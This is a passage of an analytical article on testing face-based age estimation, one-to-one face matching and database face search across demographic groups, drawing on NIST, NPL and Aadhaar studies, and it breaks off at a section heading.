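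Whether those last three figures are errors depends on the legal age limit. A website with a limit of 18 is right to admit a 20-year-old, but an American shop selling alcohol is not, because its limit is usually 21. The notation in NIST's reports on individual algorithms, such as *daon_001*, updated in April 2026, can obscure this. The reports define FPR(x, y) as the share of x-year-olds whose estimated age is at least y, and call it a false positive rate whenever x is less than y. FPR(20, 25) therefore counts as a false positive rate even if the operator wants to admit 20-year-olds.

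Hanaoka and colleagues advise measuring an age check's error at each new threshold instead of assuming that a buffer of the same length gives the same protection. A shop with a limit of 21 needs a higher challenge age than the 25 used for a limit of 18, and keeping the seven-year buffer would make it 28. This works for ROC's algorithm, which puts 10.0% of 20-year-olds at 28 or over, almost the same as the share of 17-year-olds it puts at 25 or over. For Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm, the two rates are 19.1% and 35.3%.

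Algorithms also differ so much that the challenge age alone is a poor measure of how strict an age check is. At a challenge age of 25, the 33 algorithms in the August 2025 edition admitted between 1.9% and 52.2% of 17-year-olds, with a median of 7.8%. NIST calculated the challenge age needed to keep false passes among 17-year-olds below a chosen level.

| Algorithm | Below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
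|---|---|---|---|
| Regula (July 2025) | 22 | 23 | 26 |
| Yoti (July 2025) | 24 | 26 | 30 |
| ROC (November 2023) | 26 | 27 | 30 |
| Hangzhuo AIlu (March 2025) | 31 | 32 | 36 |

An operator willing to admit up to 5% of 17-year-olds could set a challenge age of 23 with Regula's algorithm and spare many 23- and 24-year-olds a document check. With the algorithm from the Chinese company Hangzhuo AIlu, the operator would need a challenge age of 32 to stay within the same limit. These figures apply to well-lit office photos, so an operator would have to confirm them on pictures from its own users.

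The best results have changed little since. NIST keeps the test open indefinitely, and each developer may submit a new algorithm every four months. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that in the edition of 15 May 2026, Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25, at 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point. The article does not specify which ages this figure covers. If it is for 17-year-olds, it is only slightly lower than the 1.9% that the French company Idemia achieved in 2025, but far lower than the 15.2% for Dermalog's own January 2025 algorithm.

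No algorithm is yet best for every purpose. Singal (2026) points out in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the rankings shift with the threshold, the image resolution, the people tested and the weight given to each age.

### Differences by sex and birthplace

At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm, one of the best, admitted 2.4% of 17-year-olds on average, but about 9% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa. The shares of 17-year-olds that two other algorithms admitted at the same challenge age show how large the differences can be and how poorly one algorithm's results predict another's.

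| Region of birth | Innovatrics, girls | Innovatrics, boys | Neurotechnology, girls | Neurotechnology, boys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | 17% | 2% | 8% | 12% |
| West Africa | 22% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Eastern Europe | 2% | 0% | 14% | 6% |
| East Asia | 1.4% | 0.4% | 26% | 37% |
| South-East Asia | 1% | 0.3% | 23% | 26% |
| South Asia | 4% | 1.2% | 13% | 20% |

Innovatrics submitted its algorithm in June 2025 and Neurotechnology in July 2024. For people aged 18 to 24, the Innovatrics algorithm had the second-lowest MAE of all 33 on these photos, 2.3 years. An operator choosing by MAE would have picked it with confidence. It would have kept out nearly all boys and most girls, but let in about one in five girls born in West Africa. The rate for East European boys is shown as zero because the software admitted none of the several hundred in the test, so the true rate is low but may not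 be zero.

The Neurotechnology algorithm did worst on East Asian boys, a group that Innovatrics's algorithm almost never admitted. Hanaoka and colleagues expect such differences because each developer trains on its own photos, and algorithms tend to do worse on groups that are scarce in their training data.

Girls get through more often than boys with 30 of the 33 algorithms. Yoti's 2025 algorithm admitted girls aged 14 to 17 seven times as often as boys (5.6% against 0.8%). The exceptions are both of Neurotechnology's algorithms and one from Daon, which admitted 9.4% of boys and 6.7% of girls. Daon has since submitted a successor. The direction of the gap can depend on the photos. An algorithm from Youverse admitted 5.1% of girls and 2.6% of boys on application photos, but 14.3% of girls and 24.8% of boys on the lower-quality border photos.

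A new version of an algorithm does not necessarily improve on its predecessor for every group. Neurotechnology's 2023 algorithm admitted 84% of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa and 36% of those born in East Asia. The 2024 version admitted 10% and 37%, respectively. Dermalog's January 2025 version admitted 29% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia, up from 14% with the previous version.

The group with the most false passes just below the age limit will usually have the fewest false blocks just above it. Innovatrics's algorithm admitted 25% of 18-year-old women born in West Africa and 0.7% of 18-year-old men born in Eastern Europe. The rest would have had to show a document. The same tendency to overestimate the women's ages leaves 17-year-old girls born in West Africa less protected.

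### Weighting errors by who tries the gate

An operator comparing products may want one number for each kind of error, which means deciding how much each age should count. Hanaoka and colleagues propose a measure called ineffectiveness for false passes and another called inconvenience for false blocks:

Ineffectiveness = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FPRᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ pᵢ, over all ages i below the legal limit

Inconvenience = Σ wᵢ pᵢ FNRᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ pᵢ, over all ages i from the limit upwards

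The weight wᵢ is the share of the population aged i, and pᵢ is the likelihood that someone of that age will try to pass the age check. Each measure is still an error rate between 0 and 1, but ages with many likely visitors count for more. An analyst who knows that boys are more likely than girls to try to access a particular site can also weight the sexes separately.

NIST calculated both measures for a limit of 18. It assumed that adults of every age from 18 to 71 were equally common and equally likely to use the site. The last column below shows the inconvenience that a perfect age estimator would cause under the same assumption. At a challenge age of 25, it would stop everyone aged 18 to 24, which is seven of the 54 ages, or 13.0%.

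| Challenge age | Regula, ineffectiveness | Regula, inconvenience | Perfect estimator, inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

Raising the challenge age from 22 to 25 removes most of the false passes. Raising it again to 31 doubles the inconvenience and adds very little protection. Regula's inconvenience is already about as low as a perfect estimator's, so a better algorithm would hardly reduce the number of adults who have to show documents. The operator could reduce that number much further only by lowering the challenge age, which is safer with an accurate algorithm.

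A score far below the perfect estimator's is a warning sign. At a challenge age of 25, an algorithm from Viante.AI, a company in the United Arab Emirates, had an inconvenience of 3.6%, the lowest of all, because it overestimated young people's ages, so it also admitted 37% of 17-year-olds. The same caution applies to Entrust's Onfido algorithm, which had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women in the May 2026 edition, the lowest so far according to Biometric Update. The algorithm may be excellent, but a buyer can't tell without checking its false positive rate for girls.

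The formula printed for the ineffectiveness figures also doesn't match the paper's assumptions. Hanaoka and colleagues intended older minors to count for more, and assumed that the likelihood of trying is 60% at age 17 and 1.1% at age 13. The formula p = 0.6 × exp(i − 17), where i is age, produces those values, and gives 22% at age 16 and 8% at age 15. The printed formula, p = 0.6 × exp(17 − i) ÷ exp(17), makes a 13-year-old about 55 times as likely to try as a 17-year-old and puts both likelihoods close to zero.

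This looks like a misprint, but it seems to have affected the results too. The printed formula, not the intended one, reproduces the published ineffectiveness figures from NIST's own error rates for ages 14 to 17. With the intended weights, Regula's ineffectiveness is about 1.9% at a challenge age of 25, six times the published figure, and about 0.4% at 28. The correction can also reverse a ranking. The published figures put ROC's 2024 algorithm just ahead of Innovatrics's February 2025 one, at 1.2% and 1.3%. With the intended weights, they are about 5.3% and 4.4%, so Innovatrics is ahead.

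NIST offers its weights as an illustration and tells analysts to replace them. The assumption about adults needs replacing at least as much as the one about minors, because few websites have as many visitors aged 70 as aged 20. If a site's adult visitors are spread evenly over the ages from 18 to 29, a perfect estimator with a challenge age of 25 will stop seven-twelfths of them, or 58%. For most of these adults, the face scan only adds a step before the document check.

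### Live capture, attacks and retries

All these rates come from running an algorithm once on a stored photo, so they don't cover failures elsewhere in an age check. An accurate estimator won't stop a boy who holds up a picture of his 26-year-old brother, because it will correctly estimate the age of the face as 26. The site needs separate software to detect when someone shows the camera a picture, and a tester has to measure how often that software fails.

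The fallback document check can also fail. Suppose a face scan admits 2.4% of 17-year-olds, and 5% of those challenged get in with a borrowed document. In total, 7.3% get in. Raising the challenge age until the face scan admits only 0.5% would still let in 5.5% overall, because nearly all the remaining false passes come through the document check.

Retries are harder to assess. Suppose a site allows three attempts and the false positive rate for one photo is 5%. If the attempts were independent, a minor's chance of failing all three would be 0.95³, or 85.7%, and about 14% of minors would get in. If the software gave a person the same answer every time, the rate would stay at 5%.

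Real attempts fall between these extremes, because some of the error comes from the person and some from the photo. NIST's tests on Noah Kalina's self-portraits show both kinds. The persistent overestimates suggest that something lasting about his appearance causes errors. But the estimates also changed from one day's photo to the next, by an average of one to three years depending on the algorithm. To measure the error that comes from the photo, NIST also runs the algorithms on every frame of 30-second videos of 482 people who are barely moving.

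A minor whom the software usually takes for 24 has a good chance of getting in on a second or third attempt, but a minor whom it usually takes for 17 has almost none. Suppose that ten of every hundred 17-year-olds look old enough to have a 50% chance on each attempt, and the other ninety have no chance. A test with one photo per person will give a false positive rate of 5%. After three attempts, 87.5% of the ten will have got in, or 8.8% of all the 17-year-olds.

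This reasoning assumes that the attempts are alike, but a determined teenager will try to improve on the previous attempt. In the phone video of a NIST staff member, the age estimates tended to be higher while he wore thick-rimmed glasses. Someone who discovers such a trick could do better on each attempt, so even the 14% is not an upper limit. Retries also help adults. If the software first estimates a 30-year-old woman's age as 24, she may get in on her second attempt without showing a document.

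A live test should therefore count people rather than photos. The tester can give every volunteer as many attempts as the site allows and count a minor as admitted if any attempt succeeds. The tester should again report results separately for each group, because retries help most in groups with many people just below the threshold.

### Age thresholds in a national identity system

Aadhaar, India's national identity system, holds about 1.5 billion identities and records each person's declared date of birth. Some people lie about it to get benefits meant for another age group. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner et al., 2026) describes SwinAge, an age estimator for finding doubtful cases. Most of the paper's authors work for the authority that runs Aadhaar. They trained SwinAge on 1.45 million enrolment photos and tested it on 283,515 photos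 of other people. It compares the estimated age with the declared one at three thresholds: 5, below which children enrol without fingerprints or iris scans; 18, for adult rights; and 60, for pensions.

The software had an MAE of 2.94 years, similar to that of good commercial products. But with the threshold set at exactly 60, it classified 21.4% of people recorded as 60 or older as under 60. It made the opposite mistake, classifying someone under 60 as 60 or older, in only 2.6% of cases. The first mistake is more common because the software underestimates the ages of older people, by an average of 2.2 years for those over 60. MAE doesn't show this bias because it measures the size of errors, not their direction.

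Athar and colleagues also tried a margin of 2.7 years on either side of the threshold, which reduced the share of over-60s rejected to 11.0%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because people with estimates between 57.3 and 62.7 now go to a document check and count as neither accepted nor rejected. The researchers also chose the margin using the test photos, to keep false acceptances to 1%, and they warn that choosing it this way makes the results look better than they would be in use.

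With a threshold of 18 and no margin, the software accepted 5.7% of minors as adults. This figure isn't comparable with NIST's because the denominator covers everyone under 18, including babies. The rate for 17-year-olds alone must be much higher.

Nobody loses a pension because of these errors, since SwinAge only flags cases for an official to review and enrolment goes ahead in the meantime. Some of the apparent errors may be correct, because the study treats the declared age as the truth, although false declarations are what the software is meant to find. Government auditors found 57,394 people under 60 drawing old-age pensions, and if SwinAge judged one of them to be 57, the test would count that as a wrongful rejection. But fraud probably explains only a small part of the 21.4%. The researchers' software also underestimated the ages of people over 60 in public collections of celebrity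 photos and mugshots, by more than three years on average, and those people had no pension to gain by overstating their age.

Athar and colleagues found a slightly larger mean absolute error for women (3.10 years) than for men (2.79). They argue that auditors can't tell from this 0.3-year gap whom the system inconveniences, and should compare how often each group is rejected or sent to manual review, especially at the age of 60. They do not publish those rates by sex. The test included 26 transgender people, which they considered too few to report on.

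## Testing one-to-one face matching across groups

Unlike an age check, which uses one photo, a face matcher compares two, so test results depend on which photos the tester pairs. A poor choice of pairs can make a matcher look many times safer than it is.

### From two photos to a score

Suppose a bank asks a new customer to photograph his driving licence and take a selfie. The software cuts the portrait out of the licence, finds the face in each picture and aligns the two faces. A neural network then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and the software scores how similar the two templates are. The network has usually never processed a picture of this customer before, so it extracts features that, for people in general, stay the same between photos of one person and differ between people.

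The score means little by itself. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides on the state of the technology, Grother (2026) compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia gave them a score of 6,803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave them 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score as high. A 2014 algorithm from Cogent gave the same photos 2,521, which is weak evidence of a match because 48% of different-person pairs reached that score.

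To measure such rates, a tester needs many pairs of photos already known to show either the same person or different people. Same-person pairs are scarcer because they require at least two photos of the same person. NIST compares a good portrait with a medium-quality photo from an airport immigration desk, much as a document gate does. Different-person pairs are easy to produce because photos of any two people can be paired. For its 2019 study, NIST compared every photo in a set of 442,019 with every photo in a set of 441,517 showing other people, which gave 195 billion pairs.

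### Which strangers to compare

The simplest test pairs strangers at random. NIST calls this "zero effort", and it makes the software look more accurate than it is, because most random pairs are easy to tell apart. A young man from Ghana and an old woman from Poland will almost never match. If half of the photos showed men and half showed women, and the software never matched a man with a woman, half of all random pairs could not produce an error. Testing only same-sex pairs would then double the measured error rate without any change in the software.

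Comparing strangers of similar age or ancestry also raises the false match rate (FMR), and the effects multiply. NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), an annex to the 2019 study, shows this for an algorithm from 3DiVi. For people born in one fairly typical country, the FMR was about 1 in 27,000 against random strangers, 1 in 14,000 against strangers of the same sex, 1 in 7,000 when the age group also matched, and 1 in 1,400 when the country did too. Across the 24 countries in the test, matching all three raised the rate by a factor of 11 to 69.

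The matched figure is more useful for security because a woman who wants to travel on someone else's passport will look for one belonging to a woman of about her age and origin, rather than pick one at random.

Random pairing also distorts comparisons between groups. Suppose two groups each have an FMR of 1 in 1,000 among their own members and no false matches with people outside the group. One group makes up half of the test set and the other makes up 5%. With random pairs, the larger group's FMR would be measured as 1 in 2,000 and the smaller group's as 1 in 20,000. The smaller group's rate looks ten times lower only because the test seldom compares its members with each other.

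NIST therefore pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. However, NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* reports significant numbers of false matches between males and females aged 12 to 20, which same-sex pairs cannot reveal. Strangers who share these traits are also easier to tell apart than close relatives. Most matchers cannot distinguish identical twins, and Apple warns that its Face ID is less secure for people with a sibling who looks like them.

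### One threshold for 50 groups

NIST's results page, *FRTE Demographics*, covers 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. For each algorithm, NIST sets one threshold that gives an overall FMR of 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. It then calculates the share of different-person pairs in each group that reach the threshold.

Grother's slides give results for an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. Both people in each pair belong to the group named.

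| Group | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in Poland | 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 24,000 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Men aged 20 to 35, born in Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |
| Women over 65, born in Poland | 1 in 1,700 |
| Women aged 20 or under, born in Kenya | 1 in 200 |
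| Women over 65, born in Nigeria | 1 in 72 |

The first row is a range because two of Grother's charts give slightly different figures. With either figure, the software confuses older Nigerian women with each other over 200 times as often as it confuses young Polish men. Sex and age are associated with roughly a tenfold difference, the gap between older Polish women and young Polish men. Among older women, the rate is about 24 times as high for those born in Nigeria as for those born in Poland.

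Verihubs, a vendor of identity checks, gives a starker example in *NIST Face Recognition Benchmarks* (2026). It says that NIST's report 8429, published in 2022, describes a threshold that produces an FMR of 1 in 25,000 for Polish men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 35 for Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a 700-fold difference. Verihubs does not name the algorithm and is reporting NIST's result second-hand, so Grother's figures are safer to rely on.

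Every group in the table has a false match rate above the nominal 1 in 33,000. This can happen when the threshold was set on a different set of photo pairs. In the 2019 annex, for example, NIST set the threshold on mugshots and then applied it to immigration photos. An operator who sets a threshold for a rate of 1 in 33,000 should not expect that rate when an impostor resembles the document's holder.

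NIST reports false non-match rates (FNMR) by region on the same page, but it uses the airport photos and a stricter threshold, which gives an overall FMR of 0.00001. Neither choice is unreasonable, but because of them a reader cannot treat an algorithm's two rates on that page as the performance of a single gate. Grother and colleagues themselves tell testers to report the performance of a single gate.

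### Why good photos do not prevent false matches

A false match occurs when the templates of two different people are too similar, and a sharper photo does not reduce that similarity. NIST finds that false match rates differ between groups even in pristine photos. They differ because some algorithms give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group than in another.

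A modest shift in a group's scores can multiply its FMR, because operators set thresholds far out in the tail of the score distribution. Suppose the scores of different-person pairs in one group follow a bell curve, and the threshold lies four standard deviations above the average. The FMR will be about 1 in 32,000. If another group's scores follow the same curve but average one standard deviation higher, the threshold lies only three standard deviations above that group's average, and its FMR will be about 1 in 740, or 43 times higher.

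If same-person scores shift upwards too, the group will have more false matches but fewer false non-matches. Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race*, found this pattern running four matchers on MORPH, a face photo dataset widely used in research. At a fixed threshold, African-American faces had a higher FMR and a lower FNMR than white faces. For one matcher, the gap between same-person and different-person scores was about as wide in both groups, so it could separate people about equally well in each. But a single threshold still suited one group better than the other.

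Such a shift probably occurs because the training data has too few faces from some groups, and the results of Chinese developers support this explanation. Grother reports results for an algorithm that the Chinese company CloudWalk submitted in December 2020. Among women over 65, its FMR was about 1 in 5,100 for those born in China, 1 in 660 for those born in Poland and 1 in 180 for those born in Nigeria. Training data may not explain everything, though, because even this algorithm's FMR for older Chinese women was about 15 times its rate for young Chinese men.

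False non-matches usually result from a bad photo. A camera can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera fixed at one height photographs very tall and very short people from an awkward angle. Ageing and injury can also cause false non-matches by changing a face between the two pictures.

The 2019 study suggests that photography affects which groups have the highest false negative rates. On standardised mugshots, Black and white Americans had the lowest rates, and Asian and American Indian people had higher ones. On hurried border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates, especially older people. NIST attributes the change to image quality. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two archives also contain different people, and a Black American in a mugshot may differ from a traveller born in Ghana in ways unrelated to how they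 were photographed.

Image quality can also affect false matches. Grother gives an example in which reducing a face image to 32 by 24 pixels produced a high score against a stranger, and another in which the FMR rose as people turned their heads. A matcher can therefore admit more impostors when an operator uses images unlike those it was built for.

NIST has measured these differences far more thoroughly than it has explained them. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) notes that the 2019 report listed the analysis of cause and effect under "what we did not do".

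### The 2019 study and what came after

That report remains the broadest survey of the problem. Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four government archives of the same types that NIST now uses for age estimation. Most algorithms had error rates that differed between demographic groups. False positive rates often varied by a factor of ten to over a hundred, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than three.

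False positive rates on the immigration application photos differed by up to a factor of 100 between countries of birth. On US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and rates were also elevated for Black and Asian Americans. Women had more false positives than men across algorithms and archives, though sex had a smaller effect than race. Rates were lowest in middle age and higher for children and old people.

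Several algorithms developed in China reversed the usual pattern, with low false positive rates for East Asian faces. Some very accurate database-search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. Grother warned in NIST's announcement that general statements covering all algorithms are usually incorrect. That warning applies to citing the study as proof that face recognition in general is or is not biased.

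The study is seven years old, and matchers have improved a great deal since then, but false match rates have remained uneven across groups. Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* described results from 2022 in which NIST divided the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all groups' rates, an average suited to numbers that differ by large factors. For false non-matches, this ratio was between 1 and 2 for nearly every algorithm. For false matches, it ranged from just over 6 to more than 300.

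Corsight, whose software British police have used, scored 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches. The company had announced that its false match rate was equal for men and women across Black and white test groups, and its chief privacy officer said the argument that face recognition cannot be fair was "frozen in time". Both the announcement and NIST's result can be true, because NIST also separates people by age and by more regions. The announcement therefore gives little information about the risk to an older woman from West Africa, for example.

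In June 2026 Grother wrote that the false match rate of most one-to-one algorithms submitted since 2019 still depends on demographics. NIST's table of group results, dated 5 March 2025, gives each algorithm's best and worst group rates, so a buyer can check a particular version. But developers keep submitting new versions. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported strong accuracy from a later ROC algorithm, to which an older version's group results may not apply.

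### Large ratios and small rates

People who agree on NIST's numbers still disagree about how to interpret them. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives the industry's interpretation. In one example from the 2019 study, the false match rate was ten times higher for Black women than for white men, but still only 0.1%. Just four of the 116 algorithms tested on mugshots had a false match rate above 1% for any sex or racial group.

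The 1% mark is too lenient. According to Privacy SOS, a website of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch, NIST set thresholds against a benchmark for white men, such as a false match rate of 0.01%, which is a hundredth of 1%. An operator who had asked for 0.01% would not accept 1% for everybody, so there seems to be little reason for 1% to reassure the groups that get it.

Privacy SOS calls the disparities "significant, not minor", which is true of false matches. Its claim that the software works best on middle-aged white men and worse on everyone else is too sweeping. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, points out that Black men had lower false negative rates than white men with most algorithms. ITIF also emphasizes the algorithms with "undetectable" differences, but those results come from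 database search, so they do not show that a passport gate or a phone is free of the problem.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the worst group's false positive rate is often more than 100 times the best group's, but that the absolute difference is often below one percentage point. Whether a small absolute difference matters depends on who tries to gain access and how often.

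The industry's argument is strongest for a phone. Apple estimates that a random person has about a 1 in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID. Apple doesn't break this figure down by group, but if the rate for one group were 100 times worse, a stranger who found the phone would have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the same as one guess at a random four-digit passcode. Few strangers try, and an owner whom the phone fails to recognise can try again or type the code. The ratio between groups matters more at home and at work, where the people who can pick up the phone are often relatives or resemble the owner in age and ancestry. They are harder to distinguish from the owner than the random person in Apple's figure.

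An FMR of 1.4% gives weak protection at a border gate, where impostors can choose their documents. Suppose a smuggler has 50 stolen passports of Nigerian women over 65 and a client from the same group. If the gate used the Innovatrics algorithm at the threshold in the table, and each comparison were independent, the client would have about a 50% chance of matching at least one passport. With 50 passports of young Polish men and a client from that group, the chance would be about 0.3%. The smuggler could buy a commercial matcher and find the passport that best matched the client before anyone travelled.

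Most travellers are honest, and a high FMR does not delay them. Grother and colleagues note that at some gates impostors almost never appear, so only false negatives matter. If a gate rejected 1% of honest travellers in one group and 2% in another, the ratio would be only two, but 100 more people per 10,000 in the second group would have to see an officer. Critics who look only at the hundredfold ratios in FMR can miss the error that the public meets most often.

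In remote identity checks, the ratio between groups' false match rates matters a great deal, even when the rates look tiny. A fraudster gets more chances than at a border, since there is no officer and a failed attempt has few consequences. Suppose a criminal has 10,000 stolen identity records, all of people who share her sex, age group and region of birth. If the false match rate for her group is 1 in 72, she could expect to match about 139 of them, whereas a criminal in a group with a rate of 1 in 16,000 would expect fewer than one. The victims would be people in the group the software confuses most, and some might find out only when a bank asked them to repay a loan.

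A fraudster may find it easier to hold up a picture of the victim taken from social media. As at an age check, no threshold stops this, and if the separate software that detects such pictures is weak, an equal FMR across groups won't protect anyone from it. Honest applicants may be rejected because they take selfies in bad light with cheap phones, and a company without branches may have no staff to help them.

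At all three gates, the result also depends on which algorithm the operator bought and when, so a bank still running a ten-year-old matcher cannot defend it with the results of this year's best one. Verihubs argues that choosing a better algorithm lowers error rates more than demographic variation raises them, citing NIST's finding that FNMR varies more between algorithms than between groups. This finding is a good reason to replace an old matcher, but it covers only false non-matches. CloudWalk's 2020 algorithm led NIST's accuracy ranking and still had very uneven false match rates across groups. Grother lists the continued use of legacy algorithms as a risk and recommends contracts that let operators upgrade regularly.

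## Testing face search against a database

A border gate compares a traveller's face with one passport photo, while a police search compares a face with every photo in a database. Each comparison is another chance of a false match, so a matcher that almost never makes that error at the border can still return a wrong candidate in most searches of a large database. Groups with a high false match rate at the border will usually be falsely matched more often in searches too.

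### From one comparison to millions

Suppose the software compares the searched face with each of N photos separately, and every comparison has the same false match rate (FMR). The chance that none of them produces a false match is (1 − FMR)^N, so the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is:

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a set of slides on face search, gives an example in which a database holds photos of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The FMR is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the software never matches a woman with a man. For a woman who is not in the database, the FPIR is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^20,000, or 18%. For a man it is 0.8%. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, none of them in the database, they will get false candidates for about 181 women and eight men, although women make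 up a fifth of the database.

When the FPIR is low, it is close to N × FMR. For the women, this gives 20% instead of 18%. By this approximation, a database ten times larger has ten times the FPIR.

The chance that a search returns a false positive grows with the size of the database. NIST uses this growth to answer people who asked why false match rates (FMRs) as small as 1 in 10,000 matter. UK police search a database of about 19 million photos. To keep the false positive identification rate (FPIR) of such a search at 1%, the FMR would have to be about 1 in 1.9 billion.

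A larger database also changes the ratio between the groups' FPIRs. With 20,000 photos of each group and the two false match rates above, the FPIRs are 18% and 0.2%, a 90-fold difference. With 20 million photos of each, they are almost 100% and 86%. The ratio falls to about 1.2, but only because almost every search now returns a false candidate.

### Who is in the database

False matches occur mostly between people of the same sex, age and ancestry, so a group's FPIR depends on how many photos of similar people the database contains. NIST extends the approximation to cover this:

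FPIRᵢ ≈ Σⱼ nⱼ × FMRᵢⱼ

Here nⱼ is the number of photos of group j, and FMRᵢⱼ is how often the software falsely matches a face from group i with one from group j.

NIST's test database holds photos of 94,115 women born in East Asia but only 10,675 born in West Africa. An algorithm with the same FPIR for both groups would have to confuse West African women with each other about nine times as often per comparison as East Asian women. NIST therefore also publishes an implied FMR, which is a group's FPIR divided by the number of its members in the database. For one algorithm, the implied FMR was about 60 times as high for West African women as for East European women.

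The demographic make-up of a watchlist can even change which group has the highest FPIR. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, an NPL test of police systems, Tony Mansfield (2023) estimated the FPIR of software from the Japanese company NEC on two hypothetical watchlists. One had 10,000 faces, with the same demographic proportions as the Metropolitan Police's arrests, and the other had 1,000, with the proportions of South Wales Police's arrests. At a lenient threshold of 0.56, Black women had the highest rate on the Metropolitan Police list, at 1 in 920, compared with 1 in 5,800 for white men. On the South Wales list, white men had the highest rate, at 1 in 32,000, and the rate for Black women was below 1 in 100,000. These estimates rest on few false matches, but they illustrate why evaluators cannot use a test on one database to predict which group will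 have the highest rate on another.

### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that comparisons are independent, but false matches tend to cluster. Mansfield found one volunteer whose photos scored above 0.6 against five different strangers, for no reason he could identify. A search that returns five false candidates counts only once toward FPIR. When a few people account for most of the false matches, the true FPIR is therefore lower than the formula predicts from the average FMR. Having several photos of the same person in a database has a similar effect.

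Some products may also adjust each score according to the other scores in the search, so the same two photos can score differently in different databases. Others arrange the templates in a graph and compare the face with only some of them. With these designs, the FPIR may hardly rise as the database grows. This may help explain why the 2019 study found some search algorithms with no detectable difference in false positives between groups. NIST therefore advises testers to measure search separately instead of inferring its error rates from one-to-one results.

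### The algorithm behind the Police National Database

UK police search custody photos in the Police National Database to identify people in pictures from security cameras, phones, doorbells and social media. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an NPL test. The software returns the most similar faces, which a trained operator and then an investigator check. A false candidate may harm someone in the database, who could become a suspect in a crime they know nothing about, but it does not harm the unknown person in the picture.

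The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software behind these searches. The software is made by Cognitec, which the Home Office has also chosen for estimating asylum seekers' ages. NPL used the same 401 volunteers as in its later Corsight test. They were aged 12 to 76 and came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Of the volunteers, 111 were Black, 98 were Asian, 168 were white and 24 were of mixed or other ethnicity. Staff took custody-style portraits and more casual photos indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers took selfies.

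The Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 real custody photos of some 116,000 people for the database. It held about 30,000 photos of each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men), so no group had a higher FPIR merely because there were more photos of it. NPL ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own portrait in the database and 3,914 without it. When the portrait was in the database and NPL applied no threshold, the software ranked it first in 3,510 searches, ranked it second in two, and failed to process one photo.

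The table gives the FPIR at five thresholds, with the share of listed people found (TPIR) in the last row.

| | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
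| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All, FPIR | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| All, TPIR | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman who was not in the database was about 100 times as likely to return a false candidate as a search for a white woman. That ratio is rough, because the errors for white people apparently came from a single volunteer. At 0.70 the ratio was about five, but the difference was 57 percentage points, up from ten at 0.80. The FPIR at 0.80 was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

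Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive, but the software then missed people in some groups more often than in others. It found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. It failed to find the person in 17% of searches for Black men and 1% of searches for Asian men. A miss may help a guilty person escape, which harms that person's victims, who may well belong to the same group.

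The photos were much better than most police pictures. They had about 200 pixels between the eyes, staff retook blurred ones, and the database portraits were taken within a day or two of the photos NPL searched with. Custody photos may be years old, and Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reported that many Scottish custody photos are too poor for matching.

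### From 180,000 photos to 19 million

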